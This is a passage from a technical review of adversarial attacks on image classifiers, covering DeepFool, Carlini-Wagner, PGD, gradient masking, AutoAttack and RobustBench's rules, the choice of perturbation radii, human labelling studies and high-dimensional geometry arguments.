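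DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On a CIFAR-10 network with an 11.5% test error, the L2 norm of its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's norm. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4%, but took more than 50 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with about one second for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method averaged 12%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one step size for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, and a sign step is designed for L-infinity. Measured in L-infinity, its perturbations were three times as large as DeepFool's.

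DeepFool moves toward the boundary that looks nearest at each step, so it may miss the smallest perturbation. It was still accurate enough to show that the fast gradient sign method can overstate gains in robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on one-step adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method showed a large gain in robustness. DeepFool showed a smaller gain, and after the first pass through the data it showed a loss.

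### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner spent far more computation on each image to find shorter perturbations. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they combined the length of the perturbation and a loss in one function, but they chose a different loss. Their L2 attack on a target class t solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

With κ = 0, the loss f is positive while another class has a higher logit than t, and zero once t has the highest. After that, the optimiser only has to shorten the perturbation. A larger κ requires t's logit to exceed the others by a wider margin, which produces longer perturbations that transfer better to other networks.

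Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, and cross-entropy did worst of those that always succeeded. Its gradient was typically about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image, where the network is confident, but about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. The attacker therefore needs an enormous c, the weight on the loss, to start the search. Near the adversarial example, that c is about a million times too large, and the optimiser lowers the loss while doing little to keep the perturbation small. The logits change much more evenly between the two images, so a loss based on them can use one value of c throughout.

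The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces each colour value by ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w. The optimiser never has to cut off a value that has left the permitted range.
2. For a given c, it runs gradient descent with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each variable. It can start from several random points near the image to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum.
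3. It searches for the smallest c that still produces class t. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with unnecessarily long perturbations.
4. It rounds the colour values to whole steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If rounding undoes the attack, it adjusts single values until the image fools the network again.

For L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner penalised every entry of δ above a threshold τ, and lowered τ by 10% each time all the entries fell below it. Replacing ‖δ‖₂² with ‖δ‖∞ fails because that norm depends only on the largest entry, so the optimiser reduces one entry while another grows, then switches back.

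When Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong class and kept the result for the easiest one, their average L2 distance on the small CIFAR-10 network was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Both numbers are upper estimates of the same minimum distance, so DeepFool had made the network look five times as robust as it did under the new attack. Their L-infinity attack did not improve on repeated sign steps by this measure, averaging about 0.009 compared with 0.008.

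### Projected gradient descent

Robust accuracy at a fixed radius doesn't require the shortest perturbation. It only requires one that works within the budget. PGD therefore fixes the budget and looks for the point in the ball with the highest loss. Each iteration takes a step of size α in the best first-order direction for the chosen norm:

L-infinity: x′ = xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))

L2: x′ = xᵗ + α ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)/‖∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)‖₂

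If x′ lies outside the ball, a projection moves it to the nearest point inside. Under L-infinity, this means limiting each colour value separately. Under L2, it means shrinking the whole perturbation:

L-infinity: xᵢᵗ⁺¹ = min( max(x′ᵢ, xᵢ − ε), xᵢ + ε )

L2: xᵗ⁺¹ = x + (x′ − x)·min(1, ε/‖x′ − x‖₂)

Finally, the attack sets any colour value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This cannot push the image out of the ball, because it only brings values closer to their originals.

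An image with just two colour values, both 0.50, shows why repeated steps help. Suppose a classifier with two classes has the margin

m = 0.5 − 30δ₁ − 10δ₂ + 20 max(0, δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.02).

The last term behaves like a ReLU that switches on when the changes add up to more than 0.02. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, so raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin. The L-infinity budget is 0.03.

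At the original image, the gradient of the margin is (−30, −10), so the attacker should raise both values. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step to δ = (0.03, 0.03), where the first-order estimate of the margin is −0.7. But the ReLU has switched on and added 0.8, so the actual margin is 0.1 and the classifier still labels the image correctly.

PGD with α = 0.02 first moves to (0.02, 0.02), where the margin is also 0.1. The gradient there is (−10, 10), so the next step raises the first value again but lowers the second, reaching (0.04, 0.00). The projection brings this back to (0.03, 0.00). The margin is now 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the classifier is wrong.

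With an L2 budget of 0.03 and the same α, the first step reaches about (0.019, 0.006), where the margin is already −0.03. The second step reaches (0.033, −0.008). Its length of 0.034 exceeds the budget, so the projection shrinks it to (0.029, −0.007), where the margin is −0.26.

If the step size α is too small, the attack runs out of iterations before it reaches the edge of the ball, and if α is too large, it keeps jumping over the best points. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Four steps in a constant direction reach the edge, which leaves three for corrections. Their hardest test used 20 steps.

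Mądry and colleagues credited the repeated sign step to earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, but started from a random point in the ball. Different starting points can lead to different local maxima of the loss, so an attacker may run PGD several times and keep the best result. To test how much the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many distinct points, far apart and in almost perpendicular directions, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

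Restarts and extra steps still lowered the measured accuracy of adversarially trained networks somewhat. On MNIST, one such network classified 93.2% of images correctly after one run of a 40-step attack, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, the measured robust accuracy of a single network was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with 20, so the one-step figure was at least ten percentage points too high.

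### Gradient masking

PGD depends on a useful gradient. Gradient masking means that a network lacks one, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Defensive distillation, a widely noticed defence of the time, masked gradients by accident. It trains one network with all logits divided by a constant, often 100, before softmax, then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities, using the same division. The division is dropped at test time. Because training had compensated for it, the second network's logits were about 80 times as large as a normal network's.

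This scaling does not change the minimum distance, but it can reduce the computed gradient of the loss to zero. If the cat photograph's logits change from 3, 1 and 0 to 300, 100 and 0, the probability of "dog" becomes e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero and the probability of "cat" to one. The loss gradient is then exactly zero, so an attack that follows it never changes the original image.

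Papernot et al. had reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with a loss that uses the logits directly, and succeeded on every image. Distillation did make their attack use larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance needed to reach a random wrong class rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a far smaller improvement than the 0.5% success rate had suggested.

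More defences with the same flaw followed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all claiming robustness to a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets set in the defences' own papers.

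Athalye and colleagues adapted their gradient calculation to each defence. Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the colour values. For these, they ran the network normally to get its prediction, but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Rounding barely changes its input, so they could compute the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. Other defences randomly altered the image or the network on every run, which made the gradient from a single run unreliable. Averaging the gradient over several runs solved this. One such defence, which switched off random units, had been tested by its inventors with only a single gradient step. Averaging over ten runs was enough to reduce its accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

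| Defence | Obstacle to the gradient | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Passes the image through a long generative computation | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Change the image randomly, with steps that have no usable slope | over 60% | 0% |
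| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image randomly | 32.8% | 0% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack. Adversarial training without it kept an accuracy of 47% at the same budget. With the encoding, the network had trained against a weak attack and did not learn to resist a stronger one. Ordinary adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed figure.

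They also listed checks for spotting a flawed test. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and a white-box attack at least as well as one without access to the gradient. Random guessing within the ball should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A larger budget should fool more images, and an unlimited one should fool all of them, because the attacker could replace every photograph with the same grey square. Thermometer encoding had failed the white-box check in its inventors' own experiments, where adversarial examples generated on another network reduced its accuracy to 67% but the white-box attack left it at 80%.

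### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had guidelines for testing defences, but they still had to choose the attacks and tune their settings, and poor choices made a defence look more robust than it was. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test of four attacks that needs no tuning.

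The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and its loss soon stops rising, so more iterations add little. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the L-infinity ball, and shortens them when progress slows. With 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which steadies the direction.

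The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss, called the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{c≠y} z_c)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, it is −2/3. With logits of 300, 100 and 0 it is still −2/3, so inflated logits can't hide the gradient as they did in defensive distillation. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one wrong class at a time and runs it for nine classes, which on CIFAR-10 covers all of them.

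FAB, the third attack, looks for the shortest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes, so it resembles DeepFool more than PGD. It can succeed where attacks that raise the loss fail. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking them cannot stop it directly. It alters randomly placed squares in the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, using up to 5,000 queries.

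AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools the network on images 1 to 6 and another fools it on images 5 to 9. The network's robust accuracy is 40% against the first attack and 50% against the second, but only 10% against the two combined. To save time, AutoAttack runs the attacks in sequence and tries each one only on the images that the network still gets right.

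Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Several defences were broken. Some of the improvement came from the new DLR loss rather than the automatic step size. Across 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, the average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. For models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

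These results also qualify the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues. Even when PGD runs all end at a similar loss, another gradient attack, such as one with a different loss function, may find adversarial examples that they miss. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers on which it is likely to work. A classifier must meet three conditions:

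- Its gradients with respect to the image must in general not be zero. Rounding the input, for instance, makes gradient attacks useless, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- It must give the same output every time it receives the same image. Random changes make gradient estimates noisy, and if the predicted class varies from run to run, even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
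- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image, because computing a gradient through all the steps of that calculation is very difficult or expensive.

Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Measuring their real robustness takes an adaptive attack, which researchers design for a particular defence, as Athalye and colleagues did, because no standard procedure works reliably for every defence. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may exclude some good ideas, since randomness, for example, can improve robustness. They decided that reliable scores mattered more, but said they would relax the rules if reliable standard tests became available.

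A WideResNet-28-10 with standard training meets all three conditions because it has useful gradients, no randomness at test time and no inner optimisation. AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of models that meet these conditions, so the software displays a warning when a result looks unreliable. The leaderboard also records a lower score whenever another attack achieves one. For the three best CIFAR-10 entries in the RobustBench paper, additional attacks lowered the score by at most 0.06 percentage points.

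Recent work has not replaced this procedure, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. The remaining doubts concern defended networks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review that comes with testing software, cites work showing that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. It also cites evidence that researchers overestimated defences that clean up an image with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step. These defences are randomised, and the researchers had tested them with too few runs and with faulty gradients.

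In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves and similarly stable gradients from one step to the next, but their robust accuracies differed substantially. A smooth rise in the loss therefore doesn't measure robustness, and the attacker still has to count the images that change class.

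### Failed and successful attacks

An attack can miss an adversarial example because of a poor step size, an unsuitable loss or a masked gradient, but it can't find one that doesn't exist. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low. Athalye and colleagues say that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that does.

If a network still classifies half the images correctly under attack, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 50%, unless a proof rules out adversarial examples for some of the images. Years of failed attempts to break a defence make a low figure less likely but don't rule it out. For networks with standard training, this uncertainty usually disappears at the benchmark radii, because attacks find a confirmed adversarial example for essentially every image. Only the minimum distance remains uncertain,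 since a stronger attack may find a shorter perturbation.

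## From 2017: the standard radii and what they allow

Robust accuracy is always measured for one norm and one radius. On CIFAR-10, the usual radii are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Whether failure at these radii is a serious fault depends on how large the permitted changes are and whether people still see the original class in the changed image.

### The origin of the radii

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues defended the L-infinity norm with an argument about sensors, which Tanay and Griffin later summarised. A digital camera records each colour value in steps, so it loses any change much smaller than a step, even if every value in the image changes. Tanay and Griffin called the choice of norm reasonable but arbitrary, because people notice how many pixels change as well as the size of the largest change. The sensor argument also covers only changes of about one level on the 0 to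 255 scale, so it can't justify a radius of eight levels.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave another reason for preferring L-infinity to L2. A useful norm should place an image closer to noisy copies of itself than to images of other classes. Leaving out the 1s, he found that the closest MNIST digits from different classes by the L1 norm were a 7 and a 9, with an L2 distance of 3.21 and an L-infinity distance of 0.996. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.25 leaves it readable but moves it an L2 distance of 0.25 × 28 = 7, which is further than the distance to the 9. By L-infinity, the noisy 7 is only 0.25 from the original, while the 9 is almost 1 away. The L-infinity distance between digits is so large because some pixel is almost always ink in one and blank in the other, but photographs of different things can be much closer.

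Neither argument gives a radius for colour photographs. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 in 2017, and others adopted that value. For example, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) cites the 2017 paper and the TRADES paper for its radius of 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded down, or about 7.9/255. RobustBench still marks several leaderboard entries that used 0.031 instead of 8/255.

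The L2 radius has even less justification. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) found no evidence in earlier papers for the largest L2 distance that people fail to notice, and settled on 6 by trial. RobustBench uses 0.5, a twelfth of that. Croce and colleagues say they took its radii from the literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true class should stay the same. Research on provably robust networks has a different convention. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses 36/255, or about 0.14, and justifies it as common in the literature.

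For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use an L-infinity radius of 4/255. An L2 radius of 3.0 is also common, though less standard. Researchers argued for the L-infinity norm but mostly took the radii from earlier work. Using the same radii makes results comparable, but it leaves open whether those radii suit their purpose.

### Converting one budget into the other

The L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image move by up to 8 levels, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. If every value moves by the full amount, the perturbation has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, three and a half times the L2 budget.

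An attacker who spreads the L2 budget of 0.5 evenly across all 3,072 values can move each one by only 0.5/√3,072, about 0.009, or 2.3 levels. The attacker can instead use the whole budget on one value and move it by 127.5 levels, half the full range.

Neither ball contains the other. Changing every value by 8 levels satisfies the L-infinity budget but exceeds the L2 budget, while changing one value by 127.5 levels does the reverse. Changing up to 254 values by 8 levels each satisfies both budgets, since 8/255 × √254 is about 0.5. Those 254 values make up 8% of the image, or roughly 85 of its 1,024 pixels.

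How much each budget can achieve depends on the gradient. By the dual-norm formula, the L-infinity budget can change the margin by 8/255 × ‖g‖₁ to first order, and the L2 budget by 0.5 × ‖g‖₂. The ratio of the two is

(8/255 × ‖g‖₁)/(0.5 × ‖g‖₂) ≈ 0.063 × ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂.

If all the entries of the gradient g have the same size, ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is √3,072 and the L-infinity budget has about 3.5 times the effect of the L2 budget. If the entries are drawn from a bell curve, it has about 2.8 times the effect. The two budgets have the same effect if 254 entries are equal in size and the rest are zero. If only one entry is nonzero, the L2 budget has 16 times the effect of the L-infinity budget.

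Networks usually respond to much more than 254 colour values, so 8/255 is normally the harder test. This is consistent with the leaderboards on the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 entries there had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at 8/255 and 80.53% at an L2 radius of 0.5. The two networks had the same architecture but were trained differently, which may account for some of the difference.

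ImageNet classifiers often take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values. The square root of that number is about 388.

| | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity radius | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Largest L2 length within it | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| L2 radius | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| L2 radius spread evenly | 2.3 levels | 2.0 levels |
| Values that can move by the full L-infinity radius within the L2 radius | 254 (8%) | about 36,600 (24%) |
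| First-order effect of the L-infinity budget relative to the L2 budget, for equal gradient entries | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The L2 radius for ImageNet is six times as large, but it allows slightly less change per value when the change is spread evenly. If the change is concentrated on a few values, each can change much more. For example, nine colour values can each go from 0 to 1, which turns three black pixels white. As with the enlarged MNIST digits, the L2 length of a given change per value grows with the image size, so an L2 radius suits only one resolution.

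### Distances between differently labelled images

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap. No classifier can then be robust on both, because a point in the overlap would need both labels. Such overlaps would be a simple explanation for poor robust accuracy.

To check this, Yang and colleagues used an exact search to find the nearest training image with a different label, in the L-infinity norm, for every training and test image. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Twice their radius of 0.031 is 0.062, so even the closest pair was more than three times as far apart as it needed to be. Any two images they compared with different labels differ by at least 54 levels in at least one colour value.

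They found the same for MNIST, a subset of ImageNet, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They first had to remove three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, including a photograph that appeared twice with different labels. The smallest distance between the remaining training images was 0.094.

They then proved that separated classes always permit a robust classifier. Suppose that points of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each image the class of the nearest point. If an attacker moves an image of a cat by less than r, it is still less than r from the class "cat". It is more than r from every other class, because it started at least 2r away. The prediction therefore remains "cat". If the CIFAR-10 images were the only possible images, r would be 0.106, and this classifier would withstand changes of almost 27 levels.

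The proof assumes that we know every possible image of each class, but the measurements cover 60,000 photographs. For a new photograph of a cat, the nearest known image may well be a dog, and the classifier would then be wrong even without an attack. Yang and colleagues say that the result does not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on all images, but they argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare if none appear in the test set. Any finite set of different images has some separation between classes, whatever the labels, so the researchers also assigned labels at random as a control. The classes were less well separated with the random labels than with the real ones.

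To see whether a neural network could represent such a classifier, they trained one with access to the test images. It classified all of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 99.99% of them under attack. Using the test images in training would be cheating in a benchmark, but here the result shows that the architecture can fit these images robustly. Overlap between the labelled images therefore cannot explain why a standard network fails on all of them at 8/255.

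Yang and colleagues did not measure L2 distances, so their results don't settle the L2 case. Two images at an L-infinity distance of 0.212 must be at least 0.212 apart in L2, but that minimum is less than twice the L2 radius, which is 1.0. The actual L2 distances are probably much larger, since different photographs differ in most of their values.

### How fast the outputs change

If a robust classifier exists, something in training must prevent standard networks from becoming one. Yang and colleagues studied how fast a network's outputs change near an image. A function is locally Lipschitz with constant L if moving the image by a small distance t changes each output by at most L × t. An image is safe from perturbations of size up to ε if the output for its correct class exceeds every other output by more than 2Lε, because the perturbation can lower the correct output by at most Lε and raise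 another by at most Lε.

They estimated the constant by averaging, over n test images xᵢ, the steepest change they could find in the L-infinity ball:

(1/n) Σᵢ max_{x′} ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁/‖xᵢ − x′‖∞,

where f gives the outputs for all the classes. The search used ten gradient steps, so the results are lower estimates. On CIFAR-10 they used a WideResNet-40-10, a deeper relative of the WideResNet-28-10, and measured accuracy under attack with ten steps of PGD at 0.031.

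| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| Penalty on local non-linearity | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| TRADES (strongest setting) | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

The outputs of the standard network changed about 16 times as fast as those of the adversarially trained network, and 33 times as fast as those of the network trained with TRADES. But a low rate of change does not guarantee robustness, since penalizing large gradients produced nearly the same rate as adversarial training but only half the accuracy under attack. Scaling up the outputs also raises the rate without changing the minimum distance to an adversarial example, so the rate is informative only relative to the margin.

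The robust methods had a different problem, in that much of their robustness did not carry over to new images. The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 43.51% of the test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% for the strongest TRADES setting but did not help plain adversarial training. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and not from the data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

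### Images that change class within a budget

Yang and colleagues measured distances between photographs in the dataset. The ball around a photograph also contains a vast number of images that are not photographs, and only people can judge whether any of these look like another class.

Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to classify small images online. In the two CIFAR-10 experiments, they selected 100 photographs for each norm and made two altered versions of each photograph with the same budget. They designed both versions to fool an adversarially trained network. They also designed one to be as similar as possible to the original, and the other as different as possible, by a standard measure of image similarity. Each participant classified 25 images, all of the same kind.

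| Budget | Original images | Altered to look similar | Altered to look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Perturbations of the same L2 length left people almost as accurate as before or made them wrong on almost half the images, depending on the pattern. A small norm therefore does not guarantee that two images look alike, and images that do look alike can still be far apart. Sharif and colleagues give two examples of slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images whose distances from the originals are at least 15.83 in L2 and at least 0.87 in L-infinity.

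However, an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the benchmark radius, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. The researchers conceded that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller budgets. Their experiment casts doubt on the norms as measures of similarity, but it doesn't show whether a perturbation of 8/255 can change which class people see in an image.

To study what happens when a budget is too large, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for perturbations that change the label people give an image without changing the classifier's. For each MNIST digit, their program found the closest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the L-infinity budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered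 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

At a budget of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of the digits and the manual one on 26%. At 0.4, they succeeded on 37% and 88%. One network was mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change up to 0.4. It agreed with the people on only 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the manually altered ones. The proof was correct, but the network was proven to keep its label even under some changes that should have altered it.

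The existence proof by Yang and colleagues has the same limit, since the formal definition of robustness does not depend on what people see. Tramèr and colleagues explained that an overly stable network can still score well on ordinary test images because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the data contain none of the awkward cases in between.

They chose MNIST because it was the only image task with strong robustness at large radii. For photographs, they gave examples, including an ImageNet picture in which they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation with an L2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was invisible. Such replacements are possible in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels, but 19 is more than six times the common radius of 3.0. On CIFAR-10, they cited work in which perturbations of 32/255 could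 turn one class into another, and said that some recent defences trained for that radius might already be too stable.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect distance measure, which would solve the problem, is as hard as solving the classification task. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly from its nearest labelled neighbour.

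### People's answers at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people at the benchmark radius. They ran AutoAttack on their most robust CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then classified the attacked versions of those images and rated their confidence as high or low. Afterwards, the three researchers classified the original versions.

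On average, the three got about 64% of the attacked images right, 25% less than on the originals. GPT-4 got 44% right. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, the researchers assumed that people would correctly classify the other 7,371 attacked images, which the network had got right. This gives an average of 90.46%.

They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. One example is an image of a horse that people no longer recognised as a horse. In the other invalid images, people could not make out any clear object. Removing the invalid images raises the estimate of human accuracy to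 96.46%.

The exact figures are uncertain. Three researchers who knew the purpose of the study are a small and unusual sample. They saw the originals second, so they may have recognised some of them. Nobody labelled the 7,371 other images, and any human errors there would lower the estimate of 90.46%. But CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and people also misclassified some of the originals, so not every invalid image was clear before the attack. The researchers also pointed out that the attack targeted their network, not people. An attack designed to fool people might well change the apparent class of more images.

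Even so, the study undermines the usual assumption that no perturbation within 8/255 changes an image's true class. If some attacked images really do show another class, a classifier with human judgement would be marked wrong on them, so a perfect score is the wrong goal. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They took the match with the human estimate as support for a real ceiling, though two rough estimates could agree by chance. They recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the class.

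### Which perturbations affect people

Whether a perturbation fools people seems to depend a great deal on the network used to make it. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked an unusually robust one. They summarize earlier experiments as showing that perturbations made with networks that had no robust training fooled only people who had little time to look, as Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018. Sharif and colleagues add that these perturbations were larger than those researchers commonly use. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that small L2 perturbations could fool people on high-resolution ImageNet photographs, and that this was easier when the attacked network had robust training. Guo and colleagues had reported in 2022 that neurons in the primate visual system are also susceptible to adversarial attacks.

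A likely reason is that a robust network no longer responds to faint patterns that people ignore, so an attack has to alter something that people also use to recognise the object. A standard network still responds to those patterns, so an attacker can fool it without making the cat look less like a cat. The invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues are therefore a problem mainly for comparisons among the most robust networks. They can't explain why a standard network's robust accuracy is zero, because it is also zero on the other 93% of the test set.

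### The small ball as a minimal test

Critics also object that real attackers need not stay within norm budgets. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks trained to resist L-infinity perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts. It adds that attackers have used fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, which are hard to describe mathematically, and concludes that robustness to any single, simply defined type of perturbation is probably not enough.

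The usual reply accepts this. As noted earlier, Croce and colleagues treat the small ball as a necessary test but not a sufficient one. Passing it is little evidence that a classifier can handle stickers or rotated photographs. Failing it reveals a fault as long as people still see the original class. A classifier that no longer recognizes an obvious cat after its pixel values change by a few levels is faulty, whether or not any real attacker would exploit it. The small ball is also practical to use because it is exactly defined and gradient methods search it well. Croce and colleagues add that robust networks have proved useful for other purposes, such as transferring what a network has learned to a new task and making its decisions easier to interpret.

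This defence holds only for small radii. At 32/255 on CIFAR-10, or 0.4 on MNIST, a perturbation can change what the image shows, so a network that labels the new image correctly is marked wrong. At 8/255 this seems to happen on a minority of images, and mostly to networks that are already robust. The L2 radius of 0.5 is probably safer, since it allows less than a third of the L2 length allowed by 8/255, but none of these experiments tested people at that radius.

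## From 2018: explanations from high-dimensional geometry

In 2018, several groups asked whether adversarial examples are unavoidable in spaces with thousands of dimensions. If so, the geometry of the space would explain them, and no change to the network or its training could help. Yang and colleagues had not yet measured how far apart differently labelled photographs are.

### Concentration of measure

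These arguments rest on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half of the space. Suppose someone paints the northern hemisphere of a sphere of radius 1 and extends the paint 0.05 past the equator. The paint covers 52.5% of the surface in three dimensions, but about 99.7% in 3,072 dimensions.

Each coordinate of a random point on that sphere typically has a magnitude of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies within a few hundredths of the equator, and a strip extending 0.05 south of the equator contains most of the southern half.

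An isoperimetric inequality extends this to sets of any shape. Among all sets that cover half of the sphere, the hemisphere grows the least when extended by a fixed distance. So if a classifier gives at least half of the sphere a label other than "cat", almost every point on the sphere lies a short distance from that region, whatever its shape. If the images of cats are spread evenly over the sphere, almost all of them are vulnerable. This result depends on that assumption about the images, but not on the details of the network.

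### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which the true class of every point is known. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran PGD but kept each point on its own sphere, so that its true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

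They proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

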